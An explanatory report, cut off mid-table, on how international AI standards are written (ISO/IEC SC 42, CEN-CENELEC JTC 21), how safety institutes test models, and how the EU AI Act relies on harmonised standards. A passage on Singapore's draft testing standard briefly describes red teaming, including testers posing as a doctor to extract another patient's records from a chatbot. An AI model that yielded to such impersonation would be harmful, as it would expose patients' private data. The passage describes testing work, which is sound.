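# International cooperation on AI standards and safety testing beyond Europe's usual partners

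## Standards, safety institutes and Europe's usual partners

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) standards and safety testing takes two forms. Committees with members from dozens of countries write common documents on how organisations should build, manage and check AI systems. Government institutes test the most capable AI models and compare methods and results with institutes abroad. The European Union (EU) does both, and its AI Act, law since 2024, depends heavily on what the committees produce. The EU's partners have mostly been a small group of wealthy democracies, but that group is changing. Brazil signed a digital partnership with the EU in June 2026, the United Kingdom plans to launch one early in 2027, and the main forum between the EU and the United States has become inactive.

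### What a standard is

Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, formally defines a *standard* (2013) as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. An organisation that develops and publishes standards is called a standards body. MSU Libraries' *Standards Research Guide* stresses that standards are voluntary and are developed through an open process in which consumers can also give their views. A standard becomes compulsory only when a law or contract requires it.

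The rules for a teddy bear sold in a European shop illustrate the difference between a law, a standard, a test and a company policy. EU law requires the bear to be safe for a child, and a manufacturer that ignores the law can lose the right to sell it. The law does not specify how firmly the eyes must be attached. The European toy standard, EN 71, is more specific. Any part that comes off a toy for children under three must be too large to fit inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres across, roughly the width of a small child's throat. To test the bear, a laboratory pulls on an eye with a set force and, if the eye comes off, checks whether it fits inside the cylinder. The manufacturer may also have its own policy, such as embroidering all eyes, which binds no other company and which it can drop at any time.

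Companies and trade groups also publish documents that they call standards. *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), a paper from ISO, the largest international standards body, accepts that these documents may serve their purpose well, but objects that their makers do not work under the disciplines that govern formal international standards. ISO has an interest in this distinction because it sells formal standards. The distinction is still useful for AI, because the safety frameworks that leading developers write for themselves are company policies, even if they look official.

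Software that sorts job applications is a less tidy example than the bear. The AI Act obliges the firm that supplies it to run a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for design, checking and correction. A European standard for such a system came out in October 2026. It is the only standard requested for the Act that has appeared so far, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated that month. The firm might add a policy that no update ships without a manager's signature. That policy would be separate from a test, in which an engineer might feed the software a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. Unlike the toy standard, which ends in a measurement that any laboratory can repeat, the quality management standard concerns the organisation, so following it does not show that the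 firm's software treats applicants fairly.

### The bodies that write standards and the institutes that test models

Two associations in Geneva write a large share of the world's formal standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most fields, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Each country joins and votes through one national body, such as BSI in Britain. ISO and IEC have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so governments represent its member states. It publishes standards, which it calls recommendations, mainly on telecommunications and lately on some uses of AI.

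The European counterparts of ISO and IEC are the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries, including all 27 EU states as well as Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia, so people outside the Union help to write the standards on which EU law relies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, handles AI.

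A safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain set up the first in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States followed within months. The American institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU has no separate institute. Its AI Office, a department of the European Commission, represents it among the institutes, tests models and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In November 2024 ten members founded an international network of these bodies in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation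 and Science (the Network).

### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans nine practices, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring and apps that generate fake nude images of people. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. Providers of these systems can follow harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that does so is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Partly because the standards were late, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. They will apply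 from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, fall under a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission had requested no standards for these models by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity, according to European Parliament Research.

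### Who the usual partners are

The EU is a regulatory bloc, a group of countries under common or closely aligned rules. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are close to being part of it, since they apply most of the EU's single-market law. Partners are countries outside the EU and these three, and no official list separates the usual partners from the rest. European officials favour the term "like-minded", but it does little to separate them. The Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) applies it to Britain. *Shared Gains, Secure Links* (Marcus and Kizilhan, 2026), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, applies it to Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. The Commission now applies it to Brazil.

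Formal ties are a firmer basis for identifying Europe's usual partners, and three arrangements together include six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The first arrangement is the G7, a club of large industrial democracies whose meetings the EU also attends. Its members outside the Union are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The second is the Digital Partnerships, agreements to cooperate on technology, with a council that meets each year. According to the European Commission's *Digital Partnerships* page, the EU formed these with Japan in May 2022, South Korea in November 2022, Singapore in February 2023 and Canada in November 2023. The third is the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. It is no longer active, according to *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová,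 Němečková and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the EU's AI ties with twelve countries.

The United States remains on that list, even though its relationship with Europe has cooled, because so many of the leading models come from there. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, attributes the cooling to the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 rather than to any dispute over technology, and observes that the two sides were drawing closer on AI governance even as trust fell. The Commission said in April 2026 that it was discussing a new digital dialogue with Washington. In June a German news report, *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026), said that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, would lead talks covering the EU's digital cases against American companies. Blablová and colleagues call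 the United States both the main partner of European AI and its largest potential vulnerability.

Canada is moving closer to the EU. At a summit in Montréal in October 2026, the two announced that Canada would join the EU's shared supercomputing programme. They also plan to define by 2027 an "ever-closer association" short of membership, as The Brussels Times reported in *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*. Britain, a member of the Union until 2020, is only now getting a Digital Partnership. *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, by the trade association techUK, quotes the summit text, which states only that the partnership "could cover" AI security and safety. Shepherd (2026) reported in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that the partnership's structure was still unsettled.

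Usual partners are harder to identify outside the G7. South Korea's and Singapore's partnerships with the EU are only three or four years old, but both have since deepened. The EU concluded a digital trade agreement with South Korea in March 2025 and signed one with Singapore that May, which still needed ratification at the time (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2025). Both countries also helped to found the Network. They belong among the usual partners, though they are recent additions. Marcus and Kizilhan caution that the EU's Asian partnerships fall short in some respects and involve many institutions and governments whose interests only partly align.

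India is hard to classify. Its Trade and Technology Council with the EU dates from 2022, so the tie is older than Singapore's, and Blablová and colleagues count India among the three countries with the most AI agreements with individual EU states. On those grounds it could count as a usual partner, but it has no Digital Partnership and was not a founder of the Network, so it fits better with the newer partners. Brazil is more clearly a newer partner. The European Commission's *EU and Brazil deepen ties through Digital Partnership* (2026) announced the signing of the fifth Digital Partnership on 12 June 2026. Virkkunen linked it to the wish for more partners and less reliance on American technology, according to Reuters' *EU deepens Brazil ties, seeks less reliance on US tech* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU-Brazil partnership promises secure data transfers but raises key questions* explained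 that the two sides had laid the groundwork in January by recognising each other's privacy rules as comparable. The partnership's council has up to a year from the signing to hold its first meeting, so there is little to judge yet.

Kenya has no comparable digital agreement with the EU. It belongs to Partners for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative in support of the United Nations. The Brussels Times' *Canada’s EU ties grow with digital trade accord and defence collaboration* lists Australia, Barbados, Brazil and India among the other members. A joint statement by Canada and the EU (2026) dates the initiative's launch to that autumn's General Assembly. But Kenya, unlike Brazil and India, was a founder of the Network.

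China is the largest AI power outside the Network, and it has none of the formal ties that Europe's usual partners have. Even so, Blablová and colleagues name it as Europe's main partner in AI for cars, because German carmakers develop software with Chinese firms for the cars they sell in China.

| Country | Formal tie with the EU | Founder of the Network | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | G7; Trade and Technology Council, inactive | Yes | Usual |
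| United Kingdom | G7; Digital Partnership planned for early 2027 | Yes | Usual |
| Canada | G7; Digital Partnership, November 2023 | Yes | Usual |
| Japan | G7; Digital Partnership, May 2022 | Yes | Usual |
| South Korea | Digital Partnership, November 2022 | Yes | Usual, recent |
| Singapore | Digital Partnership, February 2023 | Yes | Usual, recent |
| India | Trade and Technology Council, 2022 | No | Newer |
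| Brazil | Digital Partnership, June 2026 | No | Newer |
| Kenya | Partners for Multilateralism only | Yes | Newer |
| China | None of these | No | Outside |

### Writing a standard and testing a model

Kenya and China look odd in the table because it mixes who helps write standards with who helps test models, two questions that public debate often confuses.

Countries take part in writing international standards through their national standards bodies. Any national body that belongs to ISO or IEC can ask to join the AI subcommittee, whether or not its government is like-minded. China's body votes there on the same terms as America's. The EU has no vote in ISO, but each of its 27 member states does. Delegates draft and debate text that anyone can buy once it is published, so they can work together without sharing secrets, even if they are rivals or are promoting their own industries' methods.

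Testing requires more trust, and governments choose whom they test with. The institutes need a developer's permission to examine a model unless the developer has published it for anyone to download. Their findings can also be dangerous, such as a way to make a model help with a cyberattack. The EU has its own seat in the Network, through the AI Office, alongside France's.

Standards committees and safety institutes also feed into different parts of the AI Act. Foreign experts can influence the high-risk rules through the committees whose texts Europe adopts or adapts. General-purpose models have no harmonised standard, and cooperation on them runs mostly through the AI Office and the other institutes. A vote in SC 42 does not give a country's engineers access to unreleased models, and an institute's tests of such models may not contribute to any standard. Singapore takes part in both SC 42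 and the Network, while China votes in SC 42 but has no seat in the Network.

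## International standards: how the ISO/IEC committee on AI works

China and Singapore both vote in SC 42, which is part of a larger joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). ANSI, the American national body, provides the secretariat. Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired the committee since its creation, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027.

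### Members, working groups and convenors

A national body joins SC 42 as either a participating or an observing member. Participating members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings, but need not vote. These rules come from the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's. National bodies that have not joined the committee can still vote on the last two drafts of a standard.

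SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025. In December 2020 it had 31 and 16, according to an archived ISO page. A participating member that fails to vote on a required ballot, or that misses two meetings in a row and has no experts at work, gets a reminder. If it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer.

Working groups draft the standards. SC 42 has five of its own, covering foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. It also has six joint groups with other committees, including one on health and one on testing, which it shares with the software engineering committee. A convenor leads each group for up to three years, and the committee can renew the term. National bodies nominate most of the experts, but under the Directives those experts speak for themselves, not for their country. Convenors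 must also set their nationality aside.

### From proposal to publication

A standard passes through six stages after an optional preliminary phase, in which a committee can explore an idea for up to 24 months.

| Stage | What happens | Default time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | No set length |
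| Committee | Members comment on a committee draft until they reach consensus | 8 weeks per draft, up to 16 |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft international standard | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Within 6 weeks |

To start a new project, two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve the proposal. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. A country that opposes the proposal has to give a reason, or its vote does not count.

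The ballots and comment periods take 38 weeks in total if the committee needs only one draft at each stage. Committees spend most of the remaining time drafting and answering comments, because they must respond to every comment. A project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage, and an international standard can have one extension of up to a year. If the project misses its deadline, the head office cancels it automatically.

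A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 36 participating members vote and nobody else does, the draft passes with 9 votes against, which is exactly a quarter. With 10 against, or 27.8%, it fails, although 26 of the 36 members support it.

In that example only the quarter rule matters. The two-thirds rule can matter when other national bodies vote as well. If 12 of the 36 votes came from observers who all approved, and 9 of the 24 participating members objected, only a quarter of the votes would be negative. But the draft would still fail, because only 15 of the 24 participating members, or 62.5%, would be in favour. Abstentions do not count towards the total, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A draft with 27 votes for and 9 against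 therefore passes, but it would fail if one supporter abstained, because 9 of 35 is more than a quarter.

Europe can block a draft more easily than it can pass one. Ten national bodies from EU states could together stop a draft on which 36 countries voted. Passing it would take 27 votes, so in practice Europe would need support from other regions.

Before the enquiry vote, the committee has to reach consensus. Under the Directives, this means that members broadly agree, no important group keeps up its opposition on a major point, and the committee has tried to take every party's views into account, but it does not require unanimity. The chair, with the committee's staff, judges whether an objection comes from an important enough group and whether the committee has made a fair attempt to resolve it. An objector has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but has no veto. If the chair is in doubt,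 a two-thirds vote of participating members can settle the matter. Open disagreement seems to be uncommon at plenary meetings. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 decisions, which are unanimous unless marked otherwise.

### What the main AI standards require

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning" so that other standards can use them consistently. It gives companies little to comply with, but one of its definitions might decide a contract dispute.

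ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing risk. It adapts ISO's general method to AI. An organisation identifies what could go wrong with a system, estimates how likely and serious that is, decides what to do about it, and keeps checking as the system changes. The standard offers advice rather than requirements, so it does not by itself provide a basis for certification, but certifiers can still build products around it. In October 2026, BSI, the British national standards body, launched an assessment that leads to a certificate referring to ISO/IEC 23894 and an American framework, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

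ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a management system standard to which organisations can be certified. A firm that makes a chatbot for hospitals would start by deciding which of its activities the management system covers. Its managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff would then assess the chatbot's risks, including possible effects on patients and society, and choose measures to address them. The standard's annex lists 38 such measures, including some on training data quality, records of system behaviour, information for users and dealings with suppliers. The firm may leave some out if it can justify doing so. It must also monitor results, audit itself, correct problems and have senior managers review the management system.

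An outside auditor then checks that the firm does all this. Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and since July 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 has specified the expertise their AI auditors need. A companion document, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing a system's effects on people. Like Europe's quality management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation, so the hospital cannot learn from a certificate how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

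None of these documents limits what a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) may do. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could therefore hold a certificate and release a model able to help with cyberattacks, provided that it had assessed the danger and judged it acceptable by criteria that fitted its own policy. An auditor could fault a missing assessment, but the standard contains no capability threshold.

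Standards can set hard limits, as the European toy standard does, but only on things there is an agreed way to measure. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and test results can change with the wording of the prompts or the tools the model can use. SC 42 also writes mainly for organisations of every kind, from banks to hospitals, few of which build frontier models. Politics would be a further obstacle, since the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, both vote in SC 42, and a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative.

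The committee's timetable does not suggest that such limits are close. The business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists topics that each working group may take up later. For the group on computing methods, it lists artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) as a possible topic five or more years away.

### Singapore's draft on testing generative AI

Of these documents, ISO/IEC 42119-8 comes closest to the work of a safety institute. It covers how to test systems that take text prompts and answer in text, as most chatbots do. Singapore proposed it after several years of work at home. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had developed the AI Verify testing toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. It also had the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where organisations using AI work with specialist testers. IMDA and Enterprise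 Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) names all three as foundations for the draft.

The project's proposal text in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* argues that testing methods were fragmented and that developers wanted common ones. SC 42's existing testing documents applied to every type of AI and gave little help with systems whose output is hard to predict. The proposal also cites joint model tests that safety institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025, so in this case the institutes' practice contributed to a standard.

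The draft covers two main methods. In benchmarking, testers put a fixed set of questions to a system and score the answers against criteria chosen beforehand. For the hospital chatbot, they might use 500 questions about drug doses with answers that pharmacists have checked. In red teaming, testers act more like attackers, improvising prompts and following up on whatever works. They might pose as a doctor to get the chatbot to reveal another patient's records. Benchmarking makes systems easy to compare, but it finds only the failures that testers thought to look for. Red teaming can uncover unexpected failures, but two teams may find different ones. The draft is meant to explain the strengths and limits of each method, how to interpret the results and what to document.

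The proposed standard excludes some important matters, including attacks that corrupt a model's training data or reconstruct that data from the model, and systems that work mainly with images or sound. It also rules out numerical requirements such as a minimum number of prompts. A number chosen in 2025 could soon look arbitrary, so this may help the text stay current, but it also weakens Singapore's claim that the standard will make results reproducible and comparable. One laboratory could use 200 prompts and another 20,000, and both might follow the standard. Readers could compare the two reports more easily, but they would still have to decide whether the findings were comparable.

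Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a project page from the Serbian standards body. Work began in the joint working group on testing on 12 September, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* from DIN, the German standards body. In April 2026, seven months after work began, the Singaporean agencies announced that they had "put forward" the standard.

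The announcement accompanied SC 42's 17th plenary, held in Singapore from 20 to 24 April, the first in Southeast Asia. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend, and the draft was among the subjects to be discussed. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* describes an event held alongside the meeting, where staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sat on one panel about gaps in AI standards. Chinese and American companies were thus discussing testing methods together in a third country.

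In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. The document will be a Technical Specification, which committees can publish when they cannot yet agree on a full international standard. Technical Specifications follow separate rules, so the draft may never face the enquiry vote described above. If the 36 months run from September 2025, the project has until September 2028 to be approved. Members of the software engineering committee may also vote, because ISO has decided that votes on joint projects should include the participating members of every committee involved, with one vote per country.

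IMDA and Enterprise Singapore call their draft the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. China's market regulator describes a separate guideline on handling the risks of generative AI as the world's first proposed international standard on governing the technology. Both claims can be true because the documents deal with different tasks, but they show that governments value being first.

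### How countries form their delegations

The Directives leave each national body to gather its country's views, and the three countries most prominent in this report do so differently. In the United States, the national body is ANSI, a private non-profit organisation. Companies and federal agencies such as NIST sit together on the American committee that mirrors SC 42, and the government has no final say over the committee's position. The committee gains a great deal of expertise from industry, although small firms and charities may struggle to pay for the staff time needed to take part.

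China's national body is part of the state, and its figures come from the market regulator, which briefed reporters on 24 November 2026. According to 王 and 曹 (2026), in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, a state media report, China is leading work on 29 foundational AI standards and 49 for particular industries. It has registered nearly 400 experts across ISO and IEC's work on AI, with 155 registrations in SC 42 that cover every working group. One person can hold several registrations, so China's share of SC 42's experts is at most about a fifth, based on the more than 800 individuals the committee counted a year earlier. Chinese officials present these experts as a national achievement, although the rules require experts to act in a personal capacity.

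In Singapore, government agencies lead but do not supply all the expertise. Enterprise Singapore, which promotes business and oversees standards, works with IMDA, which developed the domestic tools. The two agencies organised the plenary together. Enterprise Singapore also runs the national programme for adopting ISO/IEC 42001 and accrediting the bodies that certify compliance with it. This gives a small country an unusually coherent position, and gives the state an interest in its own tools becoming the international method.

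Nationality can also be a poor guide to who an expert works for. SC 42's plan lists David Filip, the convenor of the trustworthiness group, under the Irish national body, and the AI Verify Foundation introduces Filip as a senior director at Huawei's research centre in Ireland. The rules allow this, and it does not prove that Huawei steers the group, but counting convenors by country is not a good way to tell which companies have influence.

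### Who attends and who leads

SC 42 reports that a third of its member countries, roughly 25 of 75, are developing nations. Its plan does not define "developing nation", which can cover a large economy such as Brazil as well as a poor country. Members also do not have to attend regularly. The 35 or more national bodies expected in Singapore were about half the membership SC 42 had reported the previous September.

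Leadership is more concentrated. The plan lists 15 convenor posts, counting both posts where two committees share the lead. Ireland holds three, the United States, Japan and Britain hold two each, and China, Italy, France, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia hold one each. South Africa's is the only one in Africa, and no convenor comes from Latin America, India or Southeast Asia. Singapore has therefore gained its influence through a project rather than a convenor post.

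ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, recorded 27 participating members at its plenary in Chengdu in November 2025, including Nigeria, South Africa, Zimbabwe, Iran, Belarus and Russia. Tanzania attended as an observer. The São Paulo plenary in May 2026 had 25 participating members, and Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries there (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Kenya, which helped to found the Network, attended neither meeting. Two meetings are a small sample, and a country may skip the parent committee but work in SC 42. Still, these committees include governments well outside Europe's usual circle, but few poorer countries.

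Participation is relatively more expensive for poorer countries. Participants bear most of the total cost of a standard, which under the Directives includes experts' time, travel and the national body's own spending. Voting takes less time and money, so a national body with two employees can vote against a finished text, but it will rarely have someone to write the first draft, where most of the choices get made.

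ISO, SC 42 and member countries have tried several ways to widen participation. About half of those attending SC 42's plenaries now join online. During the Singapore plenary, IMDA, Enterprise Singapore and ANSI ran a training workshop for members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ISO also held the third in a series of global workshops during the plenary, for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. In addition, ISO runs a twinning scheme that pairs experienced members with those from developing countries. The new Directives no longer contain the scheme's rules, which ISO has moved into separate guidance (ISO, 2026).

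The agencies announced the ASEAN training without setting a target, which makes success hard to judge. A useful measure would be whether more countries in the region then nominate experts, since training a few officials will matter little if their national bodies cannot release them for the work. ANSI, the American standards body, is helping newcomers take part, but this also means they will learn the system from one of its most powerful members.

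### Slow, industry-heavy and behind a paywall

Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, told the April plenary that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace", according to Galvez (2026) in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*. The record supports his complaint. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a general specification on testing AI systems, came out in November 2025. The project appears to have entered the programme under another number in February 2022, according to Genorma's database entry *ISO/IEC AWI TS 29119-11*. That would mean it took three years and nine months, during which chatbots became a mass product. The 2022 vocabulary needed an amendment to cover generative AI, and ISO/IEC was still circulating that amendment for a vote in 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

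The new Directives partly address the slow pace of standards work. They let a committee cut the ballot on a new proposal from 12 weeks to 8, and they replace several possible timetables with the single 36-month limit. However, a deadline can cancel a late project without making the next one faster, and shorter ballots leave small national bodies less time to consult at home. Committees can also publish a Technical Specification early, as Singapore's project plans to do. A slow process may be worth accepting for broad agreement on vocabulary and management systems, but it is harder to justify for test methods because the models change so quickly.

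The charge that industry dominates SC 42 is hard to test because the committee's plan counts experts without giving their employers. Companies clearly have a strong presence and hold much of the relevant knowledge. In its defence, the committee can point to its liaison organisations, which include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and UNESCO. Those with the fullest status can propose projects and place experts in working groups, and committees must treat their comments like those of national bodies. But liaison organisations cannot vote, and a consumer group with one specialist will not match the influence of a company that sends ten. SC 42 listed reaching consumers and wider society among its challenges for 2024.

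Outside groups also have their own interests. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8 because, it says, standards "are made by those in the room". It reports that ISO/IEC 42119-2 and another testing document already cite its benchmarks as examples. MLCommons argues that citing open benchmarks helps small firms, which can use them without licence fees. That is a real benefit, but being cited in an international standard also gives MLCommons valuable publicity.

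ISO (2025) sells ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 for 159 Swiss francs. A large company can easily afford that, but it is a significant expense for a student, a journalist or a start-up that needs a dozen related documents. The usual defence is that sales help to pay for a system that governments would otherwise have to fund. This defence is stronger for national bodies, many of which sell standards at home, than for the Geneva offices, which the Directives describe as funded mainly by members' dues. Some early material is free. For example, BSI put the full reasoning for Singapore's draft online and invited anyone to comment. But a patient who wanted to know how testers had checked a hospital's chatbot would probably have to pay for the finished text to read the method.

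## Harmonised standards: how Europe ties standards to its AI law

Under the EU's AI Act, only a harmonised standard, written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives a company that follows it a legal advantage. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. Harmonised standards are written by CEN, CENELEC and a third European body, ETSI, which began in telecommunications. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated what a product must achieve and left the technical detail to standards. The AI standards are late, and most are still drafts more than three years after the first request.

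### From request to legal effect

The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. An amended version, M/613, replaced it in June 2025 to match the final law. It covers ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires each standard to include an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists the relevant requirements the standard does not cover. If a standard and the Act define a word differently, the Act's definition prevails.

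JTC 21 then drafts the standards. CEN and CENELEC created it in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. Experts from more than 20 countries join through their national bodies, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the secretariat. Seven Commission officials attend meetings as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together.

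When a draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for public enquiry. Anyone may send them comments, and each body votes on the draft. JTC 21 normally revises the text in response, and the members of CEN and CENELEC then vote formally. If the text passes, every member must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

The Commission then assesses the text. Officials from the AI Office, with help from the Commission's research centre, work through a checklist that covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could repeat the tests. If the text satisfies them, the Commission cites it. The first standard to get this far was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it later, through Implementing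 Decision 2026/2274, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox. European Parliament Research dates the harmonised standard to October.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof. If the firm whose software sorts job applications follows EN 18286, an authority that doubts its quality system has to show that the system falls short of the Act. If the firm uses its own method, it has to convince the authority that the method is good enough. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so EN 18286 provides it for Article 17, on quality management, but not for Article 10, on training data.

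Governments and the European Parliament can still object after citation. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### When no standard exists

The Act applies whether or not a harmonised standard is available. A provider without a standard has to work out what the law means by, say, an "appropriate level of accuracy", and document its reasoning. For most listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own conformity either way. But a provider of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must pay an outside assessor, known as a notified body.

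If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications. Following these also brings a presumption of conformity. Providers that don't follow them must show that their own solution is at least as good. The Commission has to repeal the specifications once it cites a harmonised standard on the same matter.

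Despite the missed deadlines described below, the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" and might issue guidance instead. Its stated reason is that standards reflect the consensus of industry and society, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it brings no presumption of conformity, so a provider relying on it would still have to prove compliance.

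### How an international text becomes a European one

Two agreements link the European bodies to their counterparts in Geneva. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can assign a project to one of them and put the same draft to a vote in both. If both approve it, the draft becomes both an ISO standard and a European standard with the prefix EN ISO. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 is a similar arrangement between IEC and CENELEC, but it gives more priority to international standards. CENELEC normally offers new projects to IEC first, and the two then vote in parallel.

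CEN can add European annexes to an international standard, including the Annex Z that links it to a law. For example, EU medical device law relies on ISO 13485, a quality management standard that CEN adopted with such annexes, so a manufacturer can use the same system for Europe and many other markets.

JTC 21 considers SC 42's documents case by case. It adopted the 2022 vocabulary as EN ISO/IEC 22989. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists two more international texts on the way to becoming European standards, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating systems that process language. Under the Commission's request, a harmonised standard may rest on an ISO or IEC text only if that text is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with the EU's values. A logging standard meets this condition more easily than a standard on how to judge risks to people,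 because logging is mostly an engineering matter.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

ISO/IEC 42001, available since December 2023, was the obvious candidate for Article 17, and companies were starting to seek certification. But in May 2024 the AI Office indicated that it was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that by September JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC. The Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because it rests on a different idea of risk and serves a different purpose.

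ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, and the organisation decides which effects matter to it. The Commission's request defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the recruitment firm's list of risks could include both the loss of a big customer and the unfair rejection of older applicants, and its managers would set the tolerance for each. Under the Act, the firm has to reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable. Its managers still have to judge what is acceptable, but they cannot take commercial concerns into account.

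ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 both concern organisations, and the standard also requires an assessment of a system's effects on individuals and society, which narrows the gap. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) finds that they differ in what they leave open. ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation runs its AI work but leaves context, contracts or the law to determine what counts as high or unacceptable risk. The table compares the standard's seven main clauses with the matching parts of Article 17.

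| Clause of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the firm does under it | What Article 17 requires in addition |
|---|---|---|
| 4, context | Chooses which activities the system covers | Cover every high-risk system the firm supplies |
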